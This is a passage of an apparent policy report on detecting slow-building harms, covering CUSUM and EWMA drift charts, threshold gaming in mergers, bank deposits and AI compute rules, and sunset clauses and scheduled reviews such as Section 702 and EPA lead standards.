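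Both charts need a fixed baseline. Suppose the hospital resets its CUSUM baseline every quarter to the mean of the previous eight scores. Those scores are on average 4.5 quarters old, so each new score falls 4.5 × 0.05, or 0.225, standard deviations below the baseline. Because this is less than the allowance of 0.5, the CUSUM would stay at zero without noise. The decline would have to be more than twice as fast for the CUSUM to rise above zero.

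A similar mistake is possible with EWMA, because the average itself moves with the scores. This is not a problem as long as the hospital compares the average with a fixed baseline. If it instead compared each new score with the latest average, the gap would level off at half a standard deviation.

Some surveillance systems use moving baselines. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012), a paper on monitoring English hospitals, mentions an American system for detecting disease outbreaks that takes its expected values from the very recent past. This suits outbreaks, which develop within days, and keeps seasonal changes from setting off alarms. The paper also suggests updating each hospital's own baseline from a moving window of past data. Such a window would gradually absorb a slow decline, so the hospital would need a second chart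 with a fixed baseline.

### Charts for yes-or-no results

Many harms come as a count of cases rather than a score. A doctor either finds a growth or doesn't. For such data, CUSUM adds a score for each case, equal to the logarithm of how much more likely the result would be if performance had changed. Take the Polish colonoscopy study, in which the rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A chart tuned to that fall would use

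- found: ln(0.224/0.284) = −0.237
- not found: ln(0.776/0.716) = +0.080

The total can't go below zero, and the alarm sounds at, say, 4.5. At the lower detection rate, the average score per case is 0.224 × (−0.237) + 0.776 × 0.080, or about 0.0093. Wald's approximation, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, gives the average number of cases before an alarm as

(*h* − 1 + e⁻ʰ) / average score = 3.51 / 0.0093 ≈ 380

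The doctors in the study each did about 34 colonoscopies without AI in the later three months. At that pace, one doctor's chart would take nearly three years to signal, while a chart that pooled all 19 doctors would take under two months.

Pooling has two drawbacks. The first is more frequent false alarms. By the same method, a chart gives a false alarm about once every 8,600 cases when performance hasn't changed. One doctor would take more than 60 years to reach that many cases, but the group would take only a little over three. The second is that a pooled chart can miss a decline in one doctor's performance. If one doctor's rate dropped to 22.4% and the other 18 stayed at 28.4%, the group's rate would fall by just 0.3 percentage points, too little for the chart to register as a decline. A hospital could run both pooled and individual charts, though the individual charts would be slow to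 detect a decline.

The same chart can catch a gradual decline, though later. Suppose the group's detection rate fell by 1% of its value each quarter. The chart's total tends to rise only once the rate is below about 25.3%, roughly halfway between the two rates, and the decline takes nearly three years to reach that point. Ignoring noise, the pooled chart would signal in the 16th quarter and a single doctor's chart in the 30th. The pooled chart needs far fewer colonoscopies than the 25,000 a year required for a before-and-after comparison, because it accumulates evidence across years.

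Patients also differ, and a doctor who sees healthier ones will find less. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, describes a version of the scores based on each patient's expected risk. With the Polish study's rates for older and younger patients (35.6% and 14.8%), finding nothing would add 0.10 to the total for an older patient but only 0.04 for a younger one. A shift towards younger patients would no longer look like a loss of skill. The adjustment can account only for recorded differences between patients.

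### When a chart could have caught Harold Shipman

The best-known test of these charts concerns Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. Most of the victims were elderly, and their deaths passed as natural. Police caught him because he had forged a will badly.

The deaths showed up clearly in the statistics. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a 2001 review that compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed with the number expected based on other local doctors. Among patients aged 65 or over who died at home or in his practice, the review estimated an excess of 175 women and 49 men. A public inquiry later examined the deaths individually and confirmed almost exactly that many victims in the age group.

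Spiegelhalter and Best report that a CUSUM could in theory have signalled at the end of 1985, thirteen years before Shipman's arrest. At least two-thirds of his known victims died after that date. But Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, found that a closely related test would have raised an alarm in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and whom they compared him with. Nobody was collecting death rates for individual family doctors at the time.

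Testing a chart on a known murderer doesn't show how many innocent doctors would also set off alarms. *Following Shipman (2003)*, a pilot study for the inquiry, ran CUSUM charts on 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. The researchers set the threshold to detect a rise of two standard deviations in mortality, after allowing for the number of doctors and for unrecorded differences between their patients. Thirty-three doctors crossed it, including Shipman. Twelve did so when the charts were set to detect a rise of four standard deviations instead. Investigators looked into the 11 besides Shipman and found that many of their patients had died in care homes, which probably explained the high death rates.

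England and Wales had at least 27,000 family doctors. If the pilot was typical, the more sensitive setting would have flagged nearly 900 of them and the stricter one about 320, and very few of those flagged would have been murderers. A confidential criminal investigation after every alarm would be a heavy burden. It would be more manageable to start by checking the data and discussing the doctor's patients, and Spiegelhalter and Best recommend this approach, treating the charts as a screening tool.

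Since 2004, British patients have registered with a practice instead of an individual doctor. Colleagues' patients now dilute any one doctor's excess deaths, as in the pooled colonoscopy chart, and a doctor who moves to another practice leaves part of the record behind.

### Testing harm reports as they arrive

Reports from the public pose a further problem because nobody knows how many people suffered the harm without reporting it. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, partly address this by checking whether any group is overrepresented in the reports. If young men are 10% of the people who received a vaccine but half of those who report a side effect, either they have the side effect more often or they are more likely to report it.

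One of their tests works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets, with each new report, that the group's share is more than *β* times its share of the population, *μ*. After every report, his money is multiplied by

1 + *λ*(*I* − *βμ*)

where *I* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ* is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. With *μ* = 10%, *β* = 2 and the largest bet, a report from the group multiplies his money by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group's true share is no more than 20%, he can't expect to gain, and the chance that his money ever reaches £10 is at most one in ten. If half the reports come from the group, he will typically have £290 after about 31 reports.

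Dai and colleagues set the threshold at £290 because they tested 29 groups at once. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at one in ten, they required 29 times the £10 they would have required for a single group. This guarantee is stronger than CUSUM's, since a CUSUM left running will eventually give a false alarm. The higher threshold delays detection only slightly, because the gambler's winnings grow exponentially once the evidence is real.

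Dai and colleagues applied three versions of the test to American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination in 2021. All three flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, between late February and late April. They flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 to 612 reports, in May and June, when vaccination of the younger boys had just begun. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. As with Shipman, the researchers knew what to look for. They had already narrowed the database to myocarditis, which in early 2021 would have required someone to take the first case studies seriously.

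Inferring a rate of harm from a share of reports requires an assumption about reporting. If a group makes up at least *β* times its expected share of the reports, and its ratio of reports to actual harm is at most *b* times the average, then its risk is at least *β*/*b* times the average. For example, if a group has 1.75 times its expected share and over-reports by no more than 25%, its risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

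This would help a regulator find out that a chatbot was harming teenagers more than adults. It wouldn't reveal a harm that grew at the same pace for everyone, because every group's share of the reports would stay the same. It would also miss harms that people don't recognise and so don't report.

### Starting a chart after the change has begun

All these charts assume a stable period from which to calculate the baseline and the standard deviation. Hospitals often have one. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used births from 2001 to 2004 to set the expected rate of newborns in poor condition, then monitored births in 2005 against it. Social trust or people's dependence on chatbots may never have been stable, or may have been stable only before anyone measured them.

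A short baseline period is risky even if the underlying rate is steady. In 2004 the British government set hospitals targets for reducing infections with MRSA, a bacterium resistant to many antibiotics. Each target was based on a single year's cases. Spiegelhalter and his co-authors describe a hospital trust in Somerset that had 37 cases in one year and 23 in the next, and the second year became its baseline. It had 40, 41 and 38 cases in the following three years and missed its target each time, mainly because the baseline count had been low by chance.

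The same error affects a CUSUM. With ten quarters of data, the estimated mean will typically be off by about 0.3 standard deviations. If the hospital sets the baseline that much too high, a chart with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 that detects only falls will give a false alarm about every 100 quarters instead of every 930. If it sets the baseline too low, the chart will take about six quarters longer to detect the radiologists' decline. Averaging over several years helps, and so does pulling extreme baselines towards the national average, which Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend.

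A baseline set after the decline has begun is still better than none. Suppose the hospital uses the average of the radiologists' first 20 quarters as its baseline, though their score was already falling, and then starts the chart. Without noise, the CUSUM would signal in the 35th quarter instead of the 24th. The hospital would still learn of the decline, but it would underestimate its size by about half a standard deviation.

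Another option is to compare an organisation with a benchmark other than its own past. The hospital regulator's charts could compare each trust with the national average or with a barely tolerable level. Comparing with the average requires no stable history, but it misses a decline that every trust shares, which would be likely if they all bought similar software. Comparing with a barely tolerable level, which resembles the Bank of England's impact tolerances, avoids that problem.

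### Few observations that depend on one another

A factory can measure hundreds of parts a day, but a national survey of trust may produce only one figure a year. At that pace, an alarm that takes 24 observations takes 24 years. Researchers can sometimes get more observations by splitting the data, for example into monthly figures for each region, but only if enough people answer each month.

Consecutive figures also tend to resemble each other, because a scandal that lowers trust one quarter will still be lowering it the next. The usual run lengths assume independent observations. If each quarter's deviation carries over half of the previous one, the total over a long period varies about 1.7 times as much as with independent figures. A CUSUM designed for independent data would then raise false alarms many times more often than intended.

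A statistician can raise the limit to compensate, but that delays real alarms. She can also predict each figure from the one before and chart the prediction errors, which are closer to independent. But a prediction based on last quarter's low score already includes part of the decline. In this example, a lasting fall of one standard deviation in the scores would lower the errors by only about 0.6 of their own standard deviation. Measuring trust more often doesn't solve the problem either, because daily figures would depend on one another even more than quarterly ones.

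### Changes in what the figures mean

A new definition or rating method can set off a false alarm or hide a real rise. A developer that has applied both the old and new versions to the same data can adjust the chart's baseline by the difference in results.

The developer should also carry the CUSUM's running total over to the new series. If the total restarts from zero after every revision, and revisions are frequent enough, it may never reach the limit.

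Cancer registry data often don't show for certain whether a patient died of the cancer or of something else. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (Tran, Kvaløy and Kørner, 2026) proposes a chart for this situation. It treats each patient's risk of death as the general population's risk plus an excess due to the disease, and monitors the excess. A similar approach might suit distress among chatbot users, with non-users as the comparison group, although non-users will become fewer and less typical as more people start using chatbots.

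### Two hundred thousand charts at once

A regulator that doesn't know where harm will appear has to watch many indicators. England's hospital regulator monitored deaths in about 1,200 groups of patients at each of 160 hospital trusts, which made nearly 200,000 possible charts. If each had the false alarm rate of the three-standard-deviation rule, more than 500 would signal by chance each period.

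Spiegelhalter and colleagues aimed to control the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false. Limits high enough to make even one false alarm unlikely would have missed most real problems. For each CUSUM, they calculated the probability of a total that high if nothing had changed. Keeping false alarms below 10% of all alarms usually gave a probability cut-off near one in a thousand. The regulator adopted that as a fixed threshold because a moving one was hard to justify to the public.

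In practice, it merged some of the smallest patient groups, and the system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Staff first checked whether the way a hospital recorded its data could explain an alert. Between August 2007 and July 2008, they took up 42 of 85 alerts with the hospitals concerned. In 2009–2010, about 30% of the alerts led a hospital to adopt an improvement plan. This suggests that many of the alerts were worth writing to a hospital about, though it doesn't prove that the plans saved lives.

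The system's most important alarms concerned Stafford Hospital. From mid-2007, the regulator's charts and a separate set run by Imperial College London both raised alerts for several kinds of patient at the hospital's trust. The trust repeatedly blamed errors in how it coded its records, an explanation that sounded reasonable for months. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes the Imperial alerts as critical in triggering the first investigation, which began in March 2008. The investigation found sustained excess deaths, particularly among emergency patients, and a long list of failures in how the trust was run.

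## Staying just below the threshold

A drift chart works only if the thing it measures doesn't react to the chart. Radiologists' skill fades at the same rate wherever a regulator sets the limit. But a company that wants to avoid a review can look up the limit and stay just under it, which is called threshold gaming. Tightening a 5% limit to 3% would catch more of the hospitals that were drifting, but a company gaming the rule would switch from 4.9% changes to 2.9% changes.

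### Salami tactics

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades. Each move differs so little from the last that his parents let it pass, and soon they are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Strategists call this salami tactics. Maass's *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed to have cut off his rivals "like slices of salami".

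Schelling explains that enforcing a commitment is burdensome, so even a firm one has a threshold below which nobody responds to violations. No state goes to war because a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. An opponent can look for that threshold by trespassing slightly and saying it was an accident if anyone objects. If nobody does, the opponent can call the trespass a precedent.

Maass turns this into a model. One state makes a small gain without asking, a move known as a fait accompli, and its rival has to decide whether to retaliate. The rival should accept the loss if

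*r* > *v*(*i* + *x*)

where *r* is the cost of retaliating, *v* the chance that retaliation would reverse the loss, *i* the influence lost, and *x* the further losses the rival expects if it does nothing. Suppose retaliation costs 4 and has an even chance of working. A rival that looks at each step alone, with *x* = 0, will accept any loss smaller than 8. It will therefore accept ten losses of 2 in a row, although it would have fought a single loss of 20. If it expected the other nine steps from the start, it would resist the first. An aggressor therefore has good reason to insist that each step is the last.

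Maass illustrates the model with the American annexation of Florida and Russia's moves into Georgia and Ukraine. He chose those cases because they fit, so they don't show how often the tactic works. He also cites a finding by the political scientist Dan Altman that since the First World War states have been about nine times as likely to gain territory by fait accompli as by threats. Altman counted 112 such seizures between 1918 and 2016, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). But some faits accomplis happen all at once, such as Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, an example from War on the Rocks. Miscalculated faits accomplis also started many of the wars since 1945, according to New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"*.

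### A cap on the total

Regulators face a similar choice, because a full investigation usually costs more than any one small change seems to justify. Suppose a hospital wants to cut the 100 sessions in which its radiologists practice without software. Each session cut saves $10,000, and each round of cuts costs $15,000 in rescheduling. A regulator reviews any round that removes five or more sessions. A review costs the hospital $200,000 and restores the sessions.

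If the hospital makes *n* rounds of cuts of *s* sessions each and avoids a review, it saves

$10,000 × *ns* − $15,000 × *n*

If the only limit is on the size of each round, the saving grows with both *s* and *n*, so the hospital's best choice is to cut four sessions every quarter. After five years it has 20 sessions left. A cap on the running total limits *ns*, however long the hospital waits, so its best choice is then to make two rounds of cuts and stop.

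| What triggers a review | Rounds in five years | Sessions lost | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sessions in one round | 20 | 80 | $500,000 |
| Also 10 sessions in any four quarters | 10 | 40 | $250,000 |
| Also 10 sessions since the start | 2 | 8 | $50,000 |

The cap works only because the review restores the sessions. If the review did nothing but cost money, the hospital could cut all 100 sessions at once, pay the $200,000 and still be $785,000 better off under any of these rules.

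### Mergers too small to report

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires firms planning a large merger in the United States to notify the government in advance. In 2001 the reporting threshold rose from about $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change as a natural experiment, comparing newly exempt deals with larger ones that still had to be reported, and mergers between competitors with other mergers. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply among them. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) puts the increase at 324 mergers a year.

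The appendix also estimates that between 1994 and 2011, firms bought competitors with total revenue of about $407 billion in deals below the 2001 threshold. That equals about 30% of the growth in revenue going to the four largest firms in each industry, though it doesn't show that the mergers caused that share of the growth. About three-quarters of these mergers were so small that they would have been exempt before 2001 too. The extra mergers that Wollmann attributes to the 2001 change involved about $53 billion in revenue, equal to less than 4% of the growth.

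Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, adds that the study's industry categories were too broad to show whether two firms competed. Firms might also have merged more often simply because merging had become cheaper and less uncertain. The study can't separate these mergers from harmful ones, as Wollmann himself acknowledged.

Wollmann's later work on kidney dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers part of this objection. Patients need treatment several times a week, so they use nearby clinics, and a local market may consist of two clinics worth $3–5 million each. A chain can therefore buy its only local competitor for far less than the threshold. The paper covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership from 1996 to 2017, around half of them exempt from reporting. When a purchase would have left a market highly concentrated,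 the authorities made the buyer sell clinics in up to nearly 90% of reportable cases and close to zero exempt ones. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by two percentage points from 86%.

He estimates that reviewing every dialysis merger would have produced benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the government $10 million. These figures come from a model and leave out the firms' own costs, but the benefits would still exceed the costs even if the estimate were off by a large amount. The dialysis chains may not have been trying to avoid review, since most clinics were worth far less than the threshold anyway. When the threshold applies to each deal separately, a chain can buy up a region clinic by clinic without review, whether or not it planned to.

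### How economists detect bunching

Economists look for bunching, an unusually large number of deals just below a threshold, to find out whether firms trim their deals to stay under it. They count the deals in each narrow band of value, then fit a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold. The curve gives an estimate of how many deals would have fallen just below the threshold if it had not existed. If they expect 100 deals and find 140, the excess is 40%.

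Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found an excess of about that size among American mergers from 2001 to 2019. To check whether something other than the law might explain it, they looked at hotel and property deals, which are always exempt, and at deals just below the following year's threshold, and found no bunching in either group. Deals just below the current threshold were more likely to involve competitors and to include earnouts, which are payments that depend on later results and give the buyer some freedom in how to value the deal. In the year after deals between competitors, average profit margins in the industry rose by 1.1 percentage points more if the deal was just below the threshold than if it was just above. Their evidence on consumer prices is much more limited because it comes from three acquisitions.

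Even this evidence can't identify which deals were deliberately kept below the threshold. If 40 of 140 deals are surplus, a deal picked at random has only a 29% chance of being one of them. Deals also cluster because people like round numbers. Wollmann counted 293 deals at exactly $50 million and almost none within a few hundred thousand dollars on either side, so he considered bunching a poor test of the 2001 change. He also pointed out that the law forbids firms to manipulate a deal's value to avoid notification. According to Kepler and colleagues, he found no bunching in dialysis either. The findings may conflict partly because of timing, since from 2005 the threshold has risen with the economy, usually to a figure nobody would otherwise choose.

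Economists see the same pattern in firm sizes. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found unusually many French firms with just under 50 employees, the size at which many labour regulations begin. Such a firm may have limited its hiring or misreported its headcount, and the count alone can't show which.

A bunching estimate also misses anyone who stays well below the threshold or hides the value being measured. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that the parties had not disclosed the price in about 60% of deals. Deals with undisclosed prices became more common after 2001, especially between competitors. When he inferred the missing prices from buyers' accounts, his estimate of exempt mergers between competitors more than doubled.

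### What small bank deposits reveal about intent

American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*, guidance from the Treasury's financial crimes office, defines structuring as breaking up transactions to evade such reports. According to the guidance, banks don't have to add together deposits made on different days for these reports, but they may have to report the pattern as suspicious. FinCEN describes a case in which the owner of a limousine business made about 15 cash deposits in five months of 2007, totaling roughly $140,000. All but two were between $9,000 and $9,900.

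A pattern like that is good evidence that someone was avoiding the report but poor evidence of why. In 2017 the inspector general who oversees the IRS (TIGTA) audited its structuring cases. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that in 91% of the 278 cases where auditors could trace the money, its owners had obtained it legally. TIGTA's announcement, *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), adds that the investigations compromised some people's rights. Structuring is illegal even with legally obtained money, so the investigators hadn't misread the law. But the seizures were meant to disrupt criminal businesses, and investigators could learn little from the deposits about who was running one.

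### Thresholds for AI

California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. A developer could stop training just below either compute threshold. It could also train a small model on the answers of another developer's large model, or have its model use more computation to answer each question, which the count of training operations excludes.

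No published study appears to show that developers cluster below a threshold for training compute, revenue or casualties, though the evidence on mergers and deposits makes clustering plausible for compute, which developers control closely. A study would be difficult because developers often keep their training compute secret and few models come near the threshold. If researchers expected five models just below it and found seven, that would be the same 40% excess as in the merger data, but it would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, which gives developers an innocent reason to train them.

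The revenue threshold matters mainly to smaller companies, because the leading developers are far above it. A company near the threshold might delay a contract until the next financial year to stay below it. Casualties are harder to adjust because a company can't ensure that deaths stop at 50, but it can describe related deaths as separate incidents.

### Developers that move their own line

A developer that sets its own threshold can rewrite the rule instead of staying below it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the world may end up less safe. Critics reply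 that the pledge mattered most in a close race, since a company with a comfortable lead can pause at little risk even without a pledge.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it would address it through other policies, such as its rules on political campaigning. This change matters more for slow-building harms than the clause about competitors, because persuasion is one of the likelier ways for a chatbot to cause them.

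Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable for a single company. But if every developer adopts the same rule, each one's standard depends on the others', and one careless release can lower them all. This is a rolling baseline in which developers compare themselves with competitors instead of with last year's figures. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the others slows the decline but doesn't set a minimum standard.

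A company can revise a threshold without gaming it. Developers wrote the early policies before they knew much about how to test for dangerous capabilities, and never correcting a bad threshold would be worse than revising it. Congress also moved the merger threshold, which has since risen to $134 million. The timing of a revision can still be informative, because a company that relaxes a limit just before its next model would cross it has more to explain. Outsiders would learn more if the company kept publishing results against the old limit for a few years, as fisheries managers can do with an old baseline. A company that drops a pledge can still pause, but others will find it harder to say when it should have.

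### What the counter-measures cost

The hospital example shows that adding up steps is the most direct remedy, and that a short look-back window only slows the cuts. Someone has to decide which steps belong together. The EU's rule for financial firms groups outages by root cause, but a regulator adding up training compute would have to decide whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train the large model it was distilled from. A permanent total also penalises honest growth. A hospital that has used up its allowance for good reasons needs a way to apply for more when it has to make another change.

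A regulator can also check later for deals that went unreported. In February 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies that review mergers, ordered five large technology companies to list their unreported acquisitions of the previous decade. According to Wollmann, the resulting report found that many of the deals would have been reportable if the threshold had counted debt and deferred payments. By then, such deals are hard to undo. Stapp cites a challenge to a completed gas merger that took 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

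Using several indicators makes gaming harder, because a change that keeps one figure low may raise another. A merger rule based on local market share as well as price would have caught many of the dialysis deals. But every extra indicator adds false alarms. With five independent indicators, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a company that has done nothing unusual would set off at least one alarm 23% of the time.

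Random audits work especially well against salami tactics, because those tactics require many steps. If a regulator audits 5% of all changes, however small, a hospital that makes one large cut has a 5% chance of an audit, while one that spreads its cuts over 20 rounds has a 64% chance of at least one. Schelling suggested something similar for states that can't defend every detail of a commitment, comparing it to an occasional booby trap placed at random. Random audits mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong. An auditor also has to look at the earlier steps, or she will approve the latest one because it is small.

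Banks often keep the thresholds for their internal alerts secret so that criminals can't stay just below them. But bank employees have leaked information to launderers, and patient criminals can find a limit by testing it. Secrecy also makes it hard for honest companies to comply and for the public to judge whether the limit is too lax. A 2021 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog by Kepler, Naiker and Stewart supports a milder form of uncertainty, in which the threshold is public but regulators also use their judgement to select deals below it for review. Companies would complain, with some reason, that they can't predict which deals will be delayed.

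Graduated duties reduce the reward for staying just below a threshold. If a company has to do almost nothing at $49 million and a great deal at $51 million, it will go to some trouble to stay under the line. Wollmann favours a simple form for small deals, which would alert the authorities to a merger without imposing a full review. Small firms would have to file more paperwork, and the authorities would have to read it. Companies can also cluster just below each step of a graduated rule, though each would gain less by doing so.

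The regulator needs graduated responses too. Maass advises states to prepare punishments short of war, because nobody believes a threat to fight over a minor loss. For the same reason, an AI regulator that can only ban a product or do nothing will usually do nothing about a small change. If it could instead order a test, freeze further changes or require the company to restore a safeguard, it could respond proportionately to an early step. But a regulator with mild options may keep using them after the total has become serious, so the rules should tie the stronger response to the running total rather than leave it to the regulator's discretion.

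## Sunset clauses and reviews held on a fixed date

A company can't avoid a review held on a fixed date by keeping an indicator just below a threshold. If a regulator has to test a hospital's radiologists every three years, the test happens whether or not anyone has noticed a decline. The hospital could still game the test by making its radiologists practise without software in the month before. Fixed reviews are also slower than a good alarm. If a problem is equally likely to begin at any time, a review every three years will find it a year and a half late on average.

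Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews differ in what happens if nobody acts. Under a sunset clause, a law or permission ends on a set date unless someone renews it. A scheduled review requires someone to reassess a rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force if the reviewer changes nothing or never finishes. A sunset clause on a permission therefore favours caution, but one on a safety rule removes the protection if the legislature is too busy or divided to vote.

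| What falls due | Interval | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Texas state agencies | 12 years | The agency closes |
| Surveillance under Section 702 | 2 years at the last full renewal | The law lapses, but court orders continue |
| US air-quality standards | 5 years | The standard stays |
| Safety reviews of nuclear plants | 10 years in many countries | Varies by country |
| Airline pilots' recent practice | 90 days | The pilot may not fly for the airline |
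| EU lists of banned and high-risk AI uses | 1 year | The lists stay |

### Fifty years of state sunset laws

In the 1930s William O. Douglas, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, suggested that the government abolish every agency within ten years of creating it, before the industry it regulated could capture it. McMurtry (2002), in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, reports that President Roosevelt was delighted by the idea but did not act on it. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and by 1982, 36 states had one. By 1990, 12 of those states had stopped using theirs. The reviews took a lot of time and money, interest groups lobbied hard, few citizens took part, and fewer agencies closed than supporters had expected.

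Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, counted 505 reviews in 11 states, mostly from the preceding decade. The states let 104 (21%) of the boards or laws expire, but 79 of those were in Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees. The other ten states let 11% expire.

Texas has one of the more successful sunset systems. According to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026), each agency first evaluates itself, then the staff of a separate commission analyse its performance, costs and necessity. The commission holds public hearings and makes recommendations, and the agency closes unless legislators act to continue it. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and merged or transferred the work of another 54. In 2025 legislators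 closed the state's Lottery Commission by declining to pass a bill to continue it, but moved the lottery to another agency.

The reviews find problems that incident reports would probably miss. In the latest round, the commission found that the state parole board did not consistently collect the data it needed for its decisions, which nobody could have learned from a single case. A review in 2018–19 found that the state's alcohol laws had hardly changed since 1935. By then the sunset process had existed for four decades, so earlier reviews had presumably left those laws alone.

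It is less clear that the reviews save money overall. The commission claims a return of $17 for every dollar the state spends on it. But Baugus and Bose cite a study by Jonathan Waller that found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

### A surveillance law that expired while the surveillance continued

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The agencies also collect messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and the FBI can search what is collected. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026), Congress last renewed the law in April 2024, for two years.

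Congress could not agree on a longer renewal before the law was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Three days before that date, it passed a ten-day extension, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported. The law lapsed on 12 June, a day after the House rejected another short extension, which Democrats had refused to support because they objected to the acting director of national intelligence. The deadline forced a vote, but the outcome depended partly on an appointment that had little to do with whether the surveillance was working or lawful.

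Even then, the agencies kept collecting. WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) explains that a federal court authorises the collection each year and its orders remain valid if the law lapses. The court had issued its latest order in March, so collection could continue until March 2027. In November the new intelligence director testified that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. A sunset clause does little in the short term if permissions granted under the law remain valid after it expires.

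The court's yearly review, which also happens on a fixed schedule, may have found more than the sunset did. According to press reports described in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court objected in its March ruling to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law has required since 2024. Eight days after the ruling, an official fact sheet put the FBI's compliance on searches of Americans at 98.9%.

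Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an advocacy piece, argues that agencies did not log searches analysts ran through filters, so audits never counted them. Suppose the FBI logged 1,000 searches and 989 followed the rules. The reported compliance rate would be 98.9%, but if analysts ran another 200 unlogged searches through the filters and none followed the rules, the true rate would be 82%. The court ruling was still secret in late October, six weeks after the legal deadline for publishing it or a summary, so outsiders could not tell how many searches the official figures omitted.

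Members of Congress were therefore debating renewal without the most relevant evidence. Some supporters wanted to attach renewal to a larger bill that Congress had to pass, which would have avoided a separate vote on whether searches of Americans' messages need a warrant. Ballotpedia's *Agency dynamics* quotes a critic who argues that sunsets make security powers more entrenched. One possible reason is that legislators accept a stronger power when it looks temporary and later find it hard to give up. But Congress can also use renewal to tighten the rules, as it did in 2024 with the record-keeping requirements that the court later enforced.

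### Thirty years between two lead standards

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its national limits on common air pollutants every five years. In 1978 the agency set a limit for lead of 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre of air. It did not change that limit until 2008, when it lowered it to 0.15. A review that began in the 1980s ended without a new limit, even though health authorities were lowering their action level for children's blood lead over the same period.

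Because this was a scheduled reassessment, the old limit stayed in force while the EPA missed its deadlines. But a missed date is easy to prove in court. An environmental group in Missouri and residents near a lead smelter sued in 2004, and a judge ordered the EPA to finish by 2008.

The review found a harm that incident reports had missed. Its evidence came largely from studies of children's intelligence and behaviour at blood lead levels too low to cause symptoms a doctor would recognise. Nearly the whole country already met the 1978 limit, so a rule that applied only when someone exceeded it would rarely have been triggered. The committee that cleared leaded gasoline in 1926 had also asked for further investigation, but set no enforceable deadline.

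### Cracks found during a ten-year inspection

Many countries require a thorough safety review of every nuclear plant about every ten years, though the United States relies mainly on continuous oversight instead. In each review, the operator checks how the plant has aged and whether it still matches its approved design, then compares it with current safety standards. A plant that has not changed can therefore look worse at each review, because the standards have risen. This benchmark moves over time, like the reference value for children's blood lead, but usually towards greater safety.

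In 2021, during a ten-year inspection at the Civaux plant in France, ultrasonic tests found cracks in pipes that would carry emergency cooling water to the reactor. No accident had prompted the tests. The operator, EDF, then found similar cracks at other reactors, and in 2022 about a dozen were out of service for checks or repairs.

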